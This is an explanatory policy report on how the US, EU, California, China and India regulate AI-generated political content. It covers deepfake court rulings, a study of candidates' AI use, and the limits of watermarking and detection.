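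Newsday reported that many of the ads with AI-generated people had a notice at the end, but a June video of Blakeman and Hochul as basketball players did not. The labelled ads show that the campaign could easily add a notice, but not that the law required one. The state's enforcement division didn't answer Newsday's questions about whether it had investigated any violations of the provision.

### California's law in court

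The main objection to these laws is that they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects. The leading case began with a video Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it should be illegal.

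California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive content about elections in the period around a vote, but satirists, and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, could publish it with a disclaimer. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content when users reported it.

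Judge John Mendez ruled AB 2839 unconstitutional in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The law treated speech differently according to its subject and viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that might hurt a candidate but not those that might help one. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

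California defended the law with real examples, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged voters to skip New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Its expert argued that people remember deepfakes, which spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but ruled against it because it hadn't shown that less restrictive measures would fail.

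He suggested that California could instead ban only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. AB 2839 let almost anyone who received the content sue. He also cited evidence from the challengers' expert that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok could work on a large scale.

The evidence about Grok now looks weak because it did so badly in NewsGuard's test. A user note also didn't stop the enhanced image of a Minneapolis shooting from spreading on X. The suggestion to target false voting information is much more persuasive. Such a law would cover the Biden robocall and could cover a bulletin like the fake RTÉ one that announced a cancelled election, without restricting jokes about a candidate's character.

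The state also argued that the satire rule only required disclosure, much as campaign finance law does. Mendez replied that the required notice could fill the screen and "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the font-size rule, but he held that it would make little sense to require labels mainly on humour while more harmful fakes carried none.

He also found the law too vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so its maker couldn't know whether it was likely to harm her chances. Even the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video.

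California's law did exempt labelled satire, and Judge Mendez had several other objections to it, so *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* oversimplifies when it attributes his ruling to the lack of a satire exemption. It gives the same explanation for the ruling that overturned Hawaii's law. Mendez's order doesn't decide whether disclosure laws such as Oregon's, which allows labelled deepfakes and leaves satire alone, can stand. But he would apply strict scrutiny to any law that compels political speakers to add a notice, so those laws could be struck down too.

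The judge's order of 29 August 2025 stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies that sued, but not against anyone else. He had already blocked AB 2655 that month under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the challengers' reply, concerns only AB 2655. It argues that a platform would have just 36 hours to determine whether one of at least 866 candidates had really said something.

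### The same video in Minnesota

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Elon Musk had shared the Harris video on X without saying it was parody, and Franson had shared Musk's post. A disclosure in a title or description can easily disappear when someone else shares the clip, as happened here.

Minnesota's law covers only material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that Kohls's videos fell outside this definition because he had labelled them as parody. The court concluded that Kohls therefore faced no threat of prosecution and had no right to sue.

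Franson did have the right to sue, since she had shared the video without a label. But the court refused to suspend the law for her while the case continued, because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask. She had voted for the law in 2023. The court didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

The two courts reached different results on the same video partly because the statutes differ. A simple parody label was enough to avoid Minnesota's ban, but California prescribed the label's wording and size. Minnesota's approach burdens satirists less, although an ordinary person who reposts the clip could face a criminal charge.

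Minnesota argued that free speech alone couldn't counter deepfakes and submitted two expert statements in support. One cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded the statement, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The mistake has no bearing on whether the state's argument was right.

The appeals court has since refused to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by Musk's X Corp. In December 2025 the trial judge dismissed X's claim under Section 230 but left its free-speech claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota's ban remains in force.

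### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires AI disclosures in campaign ads, and Axios called federal legislation "essentially nonexistent" in September 2026. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none became law before the midterms.

Representative Shontel Brown's October 2026 proposal would require simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry an "AI Disclaimer" statement or a symbol containing the letters "AI", similar to the copyright sign. An earlier version would also have banned using AI to cheat people out of their right to vote, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*.

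The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, which House members introduced in July, is broader. It would require a statement in any political ad that used generative AI for images, audio or video, so it would apparently cover an AI-generated handshake as well as a fake version of an opponent. The AI Ads Act, described in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), would prohibit fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates instead of requiring a notice.

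A small symbol like Brown's would be easier to defend in court than a notice that fills the screen. But viewers would also be more likely to miss it, as Hany Farid missed the faint notice on an earlier Talarico ad. A national symbol might become familiar, as the copyright sign has, but only if campaigns used it consistently over several elections.

### AI content from 12,977 candidates

Officials can't enforce a disclosure law well without knowing which campaigns use AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues tried to measure campaigns' AI use with tools that a regulator or journalist could also use. They started with a list of 12,977 candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025 and collected the text and images they could find on campaign websites, in emails and on X.

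A commercial detector flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as at least partly AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose AI model, flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images. Two researchers then examined 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. They found only one disclosure on the campaign websites.

The image figure is less reliable than it seems. The researchers first tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. They report 5.2% false positives and 16.5% false negatives, but these are shares of all 340 images. The model therefore wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 non-AI images (one in ten) and missed about 56 of the 170 AI images (one in three).

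With that false-alarm rate, the model would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no candidate had used AI. It flagged only 6.1%, so it must have made fewer false alarms on campaign images than in the test. Perhaps ordinary photographs of rallies are easier to recognise as real. Some labels in the earlier study may also have been wrong.

If the model still caught 67% of AI images and wrongly flagged a share *f* of the others, the true share of AI images would be:

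(0.061 − f) / (0.67 − f)

| Non-AI images wrongly flagged | True share of AI images | Share of flagged images that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 47% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 81% |

A false-alarm rate just a few percentage points higher would turn an underestimate into a large overestimate. The 6.1% is therefore the share this model flags, and the true share could plausibly be well above or below it.

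Detector error could also explain some of the missing disclosures, because a candidate has nothing to disclose about a real photograph. If 47% of the flags were mistakes, about 237 of the 505 posts would contain no AI image, but the other 268 would still contain undisclosed AI images. The finding that candidates rarely disclose AI use would therefore hold even with a fairly high error rate, although the 6.1% figure would not.

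Rare disclosure doesn't necessarily mean widespread lawbreaking. The researchers didn't judge whether the images were deceptive, and most state laws don't cover an AI-generated picture of a flag or a new bridge. They collected posts on X from five months before each election to one month after, so a law that applies only in the 90 days before an election would cover about half of that period. Some laws are broader, including Wisconsin's, which Gueorguieva and colleagues don't class as limited to deception.

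The study also left out video, the format of the Paxton, Lockwood and Blakeman ads. Its findings apply more to everyday campaign material than to the deepfakes lawmakers had in mind.

### Comparing candidates with and without a law

Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested whether candidates used less AI after a state law took effect. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law, and accounted for changes in other states over the same years. They found no overall association between the laws and AI use.

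| Candidates | Estimated difference in AI use under a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

These numbers are on a transformed scale, so −0.035 doesn't mean a fall of 3.5 percentage points. Only the federal interval excludes zero, and the researchers caution that even that result isn't evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

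That caution is justified because the estimate for state candidates is almost as large as the federal one but less precise, so the results don't show that laws affect federal campaigns and not state ones. Also, all but 18 of the 956 places for federal candidates on the study's list are for 2024 races. Few states can have had federal candidates on the list both before and after their law took effect, so the federal estimate seems to depend on a handful of races.

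The study dates California's law to 1 January 2024, although Governor Newsom signed it that September and a court blocked it on 2 October. Under the study's rules, Californians who ran that November would count as regulated candidates, even though the state couldn't enforce the law against them on election day.

The lack of an overall association is therefore weak evidence that the laws failed. A law against deceptive deepfakes could work perfectly and leave these figures unchanged, because candidates could still use AI for the harmless pictures and policy pages that the study counts.

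## The EU labelling rules and their counterparts elsewhere

Most US state laws on AI in elections regulate whoever publishes a deceptive ad. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also regulates the company whose software made the ad, and applies year-round to material on any subject.

Suppose an Irish political party uses a commercial video generator to make a clip of a rival minister announcing in a speech that she will close a hospital, which she has never said. The European Commission's (2026) final guidelines on Article 50 give a very similar video, of someone resembling a politician making a speech, as an example of a deepfake. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show regulators and companies how the Commission interprets the law.

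### The provider's hidden mark

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the provider, which is the company that supplies the generator, must ensure that the clip has a machine-readable mark and is detectable as AI-generated. The marking and detection must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, and the company can take account of costs, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art.

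Under the guidelines, a solution is effective if it lets people recognise the company's output, reliable if it is accurate on unaltered files, and robust if it still works after common changes and deliberate attacks. Solutions are interoperable if they work together even when they come from different companies.

The company has to mark both the picture and the sound of the minister's clip and provide a way to check the marks, because a hidden mark that nobody can read doesn't satisfy the law. It doesn't have to record the clip's full history, and the Commission's guidelines discourage processing information about the person who made it. This should reassure people who worry that marks could expose anonymous photographers.

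Providers don't have to mark standard edits, or changes that don't substantially alter the original material or its meaning. If the party used AI to brighten a real recording of the minister, the software could leave it unmarked, but it would have to mark a version in which the party had replaced her face or cloned her voice. Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes are also exempt.

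The editing exception could miss some harmful pictures. The guidelines exempt "sharpening for enhanced clarity", but AI sharpening can invent detail. Some people who saw the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's shooting thought he was holding a gun. The exception shouldn't cover that picture, because the edit changed its meaning, but the supplier of a sharpening tool can't easily predict when this will happen. If it marked every sharpened picture, a slightly sharper holiday photograph would carry the same mark as an invented scene.

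### The deployer's visible notice

The party, as the deployer, must clearly tell viewers that AI generated or manipulated the clip, no later than when they first see it. The provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this requirement because people can't see it, and neither does a notice in the party's terms of use. The notice in Ken Paxton's ad appeared after 20 seconds, which would probably be too late under these rules.

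Unlike the Texas ban, the duty applies even if the party didn't intend to deceive anyone. The Commission also rejects a test based on the average viewer, so a clip may count as a deepfake if the party can expect it to reach children or elderly people, some of whom would take it for real.

However, Article 50 only requires the party to disclose that AI made the clip. Viewers who see the disclosure might still take the clip for a reconstruction of a real announcement and believe that the minister plans to close the hospital.

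If the clip is part of an evidently satirical, artistic, creative or fictional work, the party must still disclose the deepfake, but it can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This may resolve Judge Mendez's objection that California's compulsory notice would ruin the joke, depending on how small or discreet a notice regulators accept.

The exception also covers only "evidently" creative work, so the Commission excludes content whose nature might be unclear to the audience. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A realistic deepfake of a minister announcing a plausible closure would therefore need the full notice, even if the party's staff found it funny. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deepfake, because nobody would take it for real.

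The exception for editorial review covers only text, so the clip would need a notice no matter how carefully the party's staff reviewed it. If the party also publishes an AI-written article about hospital closures, it can leave out the AI notice if a knowledgeable person checks the substance, including the facts, and a named person or organisation takes responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check isn't enough, and any substantial AI rewriting after approval cancels the exception. A well-organised campaign could probably leave most of its AI-written text unlabelled in this way.

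### People and platforms outside the duty

Article 50 doesn't require a notice from a supporter who makes the same clip for personal reasons. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists making deepfakes and posting them on social media as an example of personal activity outside the Act. The supporter would become a deployer if he regularly earned money from this activity.

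This is a large gap, because many political fakes come from accounts whose owners can't be identified. Nobody knows who made the fake RTÉ bulletin. If a private person made it alone, that person would have had no duty to label it even if Article 50 had already applied, though the AI tool's provider would still have had to include a hidden mark.

Article 50 doesn't require Facebook to show viewers that mark either. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and make them identifiable. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. Unlike Article 50, it covers fakes made without AI. It lists prominent labels on realistic fakes as one possible measure, but lets platforms choose which measures to take.

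### Fines, dates and enforcement

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or, if it is a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so an advertising agency with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

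The duties began in stages:

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Independent experts' Code of Practice published |
| 8–9 July 2026 | The Commission finds the code adequate and the AI Board, which represents member states, agrees |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its final guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking and detection duties begin for systems already on the market before 2 August |
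| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for companies that signed the code's marking section to make their detection tools work together |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) introduced the four-month delay for older systems. It appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before Article 50 took effect. The delay applied only to providers, so deployers had to label new deepfakes from 2 August even if the generator's provider didn't yet have to mark its output. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes made before that date.

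Rijsbosch and colleagues tested platforms' labels on 21 September, during this delay, so some unmarked files in their test may have come from generators that still had more than two months to comply. Their results are a useful starting point for later audits, but they don't show how well providers obey the law.

The delay has ended. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) notes that a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began on the same day. Violating that ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Some news reports wrongly applied this limit to missing marks.

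National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. The minister could therefore have to deal with one regulator about the generator and another about the party.

Poland's AI enforcement office began work on 28 October and was the first national body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December, which is unsurprising so soon after the deadline.

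### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves companies to work out how to meet these duties, but the voluntary Code of Practice gives them a more detailed method. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports over 187 participants. One section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers. According to PPC Land, "will" in the code introduces measures that are compulsory for signatories, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones.

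For the minister's clip, a provider that has signed the code must both add digitally signed metadata that records the use of AI and hide a watermark in the content itself. Keeping a fingerprint or a log is optional. IPTC (2026) points out that the code doesn't name C2PA, but that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata.

Signatories must also preserve existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user feeds marked content into their tools, and must forbid users from deliberately removing the marks. If someone edited the minister's clip with another signatory's tool, the tool should keep the clip's record.

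Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) compares the code with the law and the guidelines, and shows that the code is stricter in one respect. The guidelines allow a single marking technique if it meets the legal standard, while the code's signatories agree to use two for content that people share online. Using two seems wise, since they have different weaknesses.

Anyone must be able to check a clip free of charge, with limited exceptions for heavy users of small providers' tools. The result must be clear and show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or another method.

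The deployers' section covers what viewers see. A party that had signed it would place an "AI" icon or an equivalent label at the beginning of the clip, after interruptions and at regular intervals. It would have to keep the label uncovered and make it perceptible to people with disabilities. For a fake radio interview, the party would have to include a short spoken notice at the beginning.

The EU icon is optional and comes in three versions. The basic one shows that AI was involved. According to PayTechLaw, the second is for content generated entirely by AI, and the third is for human-made content partly modified with AI.

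This distinction improves on vague labels such as "AI info", but it works badly for some videos. If the party used AI to animate a real photograph of the minister, it might choose the "partially modified" icon. Viewers could then assume that most of the speech was real, although AI had generated every word and movement. The basic icon with a sentence such as "The minister never gave this speech" would be much clearer, but the code doesn't require such a sentence.

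### What signing brings, and who has signed

Signing the code gives companies a predictable way to show that they comply. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged the code adequate in its opinion of 8 July. Regulators will focus on whether signatories have followed the code, and may reduce a fine if they have.

Companies that don't sign the code aren't breaking the law, but the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that they may have to compare their own measures with the code's, explain the differences and answer more requests for information. A company can sign one section without the other, but it can't choose individual commitments within a section.

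The European Commission's list had 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta signed although it had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models, as PPC Land reports.

The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok or Midjourney. That doesn't mean they refused, and they may comply in other ways. But the gaps matter for political video, because Google is the only company on the list that made any of the seven generators in the DF26 experiment. The missing companies include the makers of Grok Imagine, Kling, Wan, HunyuanVideo and LTX, and viewers found LTX's clips the hardest to recognise as fake.

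The deployers that have signed are mostly marketing agencies, small technology firms and news sites, and none is recognisably a political party. The signatories therefore include few of the organisations most likely to make a video like the one of the minister, but the law applies to those organisations whether or not they sign.

### California, China and India

Other governments require platforms to do more of the work. The table describes California's AI Transparency Act as amended in October 2025, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, and India's February 2026 amendment to its Information Technology Rules.

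| Law | Who must act | Visible or hidden mark | What platforms must do | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Hidden mark from the provider, visible notice from the deployer | Nothing under Article 50 unless they are also providers or deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems |
| California | Providers with over a million monthly users; later, large platforms and camera makers | Hidden mark compulsory; users can choose a visible one | From 2027, look for provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 2 August 2026 for providers |
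| China | Providers, platforms and users | Both | Check metadata and label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Online services that help users make or share synthetic media | Both; hidden mark where technically feasible | Large social platforms must ask users to declare synthetic media, check their answers and label it | 20 February 2026 |

If a political party in California made the minister's clip with a popular generator, the hidden mark would identify the company, the system and the time of creation. The company would also have to offer a visible notice, but the party could decline it. Any duty to warn voters would come from the state's election laws, which courts have partly blocked.

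Article 50 allows a platform to read the provider's mark and then discard it, but California's law will prohibit this from January 2027. Californians could therefore benefit more than Europeans from marks that European law requires. From 2028, California will also require new cameras and phones to offer a hidden record of origin, which could eventually help witnesses prove that their recordings are genuine.

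China's rules require platforms to label clips for viewers based on the evidence that AI was used. If a platform finds an AI mark in a clip's metadata, it must label the clip as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares the use of AI, it must label the clip as possibly synthetic. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the clip as suspected synthetic content.

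These labels show viewers how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI" label doesn't. But the "suspected" label depends on detectors, which make many mistakes. A genuine video of police violence could be labelled "suspected", and officials could then use the label to dismiss the video.

India's rules depend on detectors too, because large platforms must check whether users' declarations are true. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic media through can lose its legal protection for what users post, so it has a strong reason to label anything doubtful, including real recordings. The government first proposed labels covering at least a tenth of the picture, but the rules now require a prominent label instead. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36, which could stop a fake quickly but leaves little time to challenge a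 mistaken order.

### Requiring technology that isn't yet reliable

The main practical objection to these laws is that they require marks and detectors to do things that neither can yet do reliably. IPTC writes that no technical solution currently meets all four of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission's definition of "robust" includes resistance to deliberate attacks, but researchers have removed watermarks almost perfectly. Companies also had to comply before common technical standards were ready. On the day the delay ended, 凤凰网 reported that officials were still drafting them.

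Supporters of the Act reply that it requires only what is technically feasible. The guidelines confirm that a provider doesn't have to use a technique that is still in development or unavailable on the market. But a provider can't call a technique infeasible just because it lacks the staff or skills to use it. Providers must also update their marks as technology improves, so the standard should rise over time.

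The feasibility rule is a good answer to the complaint that the law is unfair to companies, because it makes the law possible to obey, but it is much less reassuring to viewers. If no available watermark can survive a determined attack, a provider can comply fully and still produce a clip whose mark an attacker removes in minutes. Viewers therefore can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a video is real.

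The law may do more good by pushing companies to cooperate. People who want to check an unknown clip may now have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, the code's signatories must either send queries to the right detectors through a common standard or put a public "signpost" in the file that shows which detector to use.

If there are many detectors, the signpost would help by letting a viewer run only the relevant one. If a viewer instead ran a genuine clip through 50 detectors, each of which wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of unmarked files, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, assuming their mistakes are independent. But people could remove or forge the signpost, so investigators would still need the wider search.

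Some companies are already cooperating. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as Google's partners in its work on AI transparency. The code can't explain all of this cooperation, since OpenAI adopted Google's watermark before the final version appeared. But companies knew the legal duty was coming, and the deadline gives them a reason to include competitors they might otherwise leave out.

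Better cooperation between detectors still won't help most viewers, because they never use one to check content. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Commission's guidelines support her point. Article 50 requires people to receive information by the time of "first exposure", but for hidden marks the Commission takes this to mean when someone opens a detector to check the content.

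Hidden marks could help these viewers if platforms automatically turned the marks into labels. Suppose generators mark 60% of AI videos and platforms label 60% of the marked ones. Viewers would then see labels on 36% of AI videos. If generators marked every video but platforms still labelled only 60% of the marked ones, that share would rise only to 60%. To raise it further, the EU would have to persuade or require platforms to read the marks, as California plans to do.

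Open models limit what all of these rules can achieve. Article 50 covers open-source systems too, so a developer who releases one has to include marking, but users can still switch the marking off. If a user then posts a deepfake of a minister for personal reasons, there may be no breach of Article 50.
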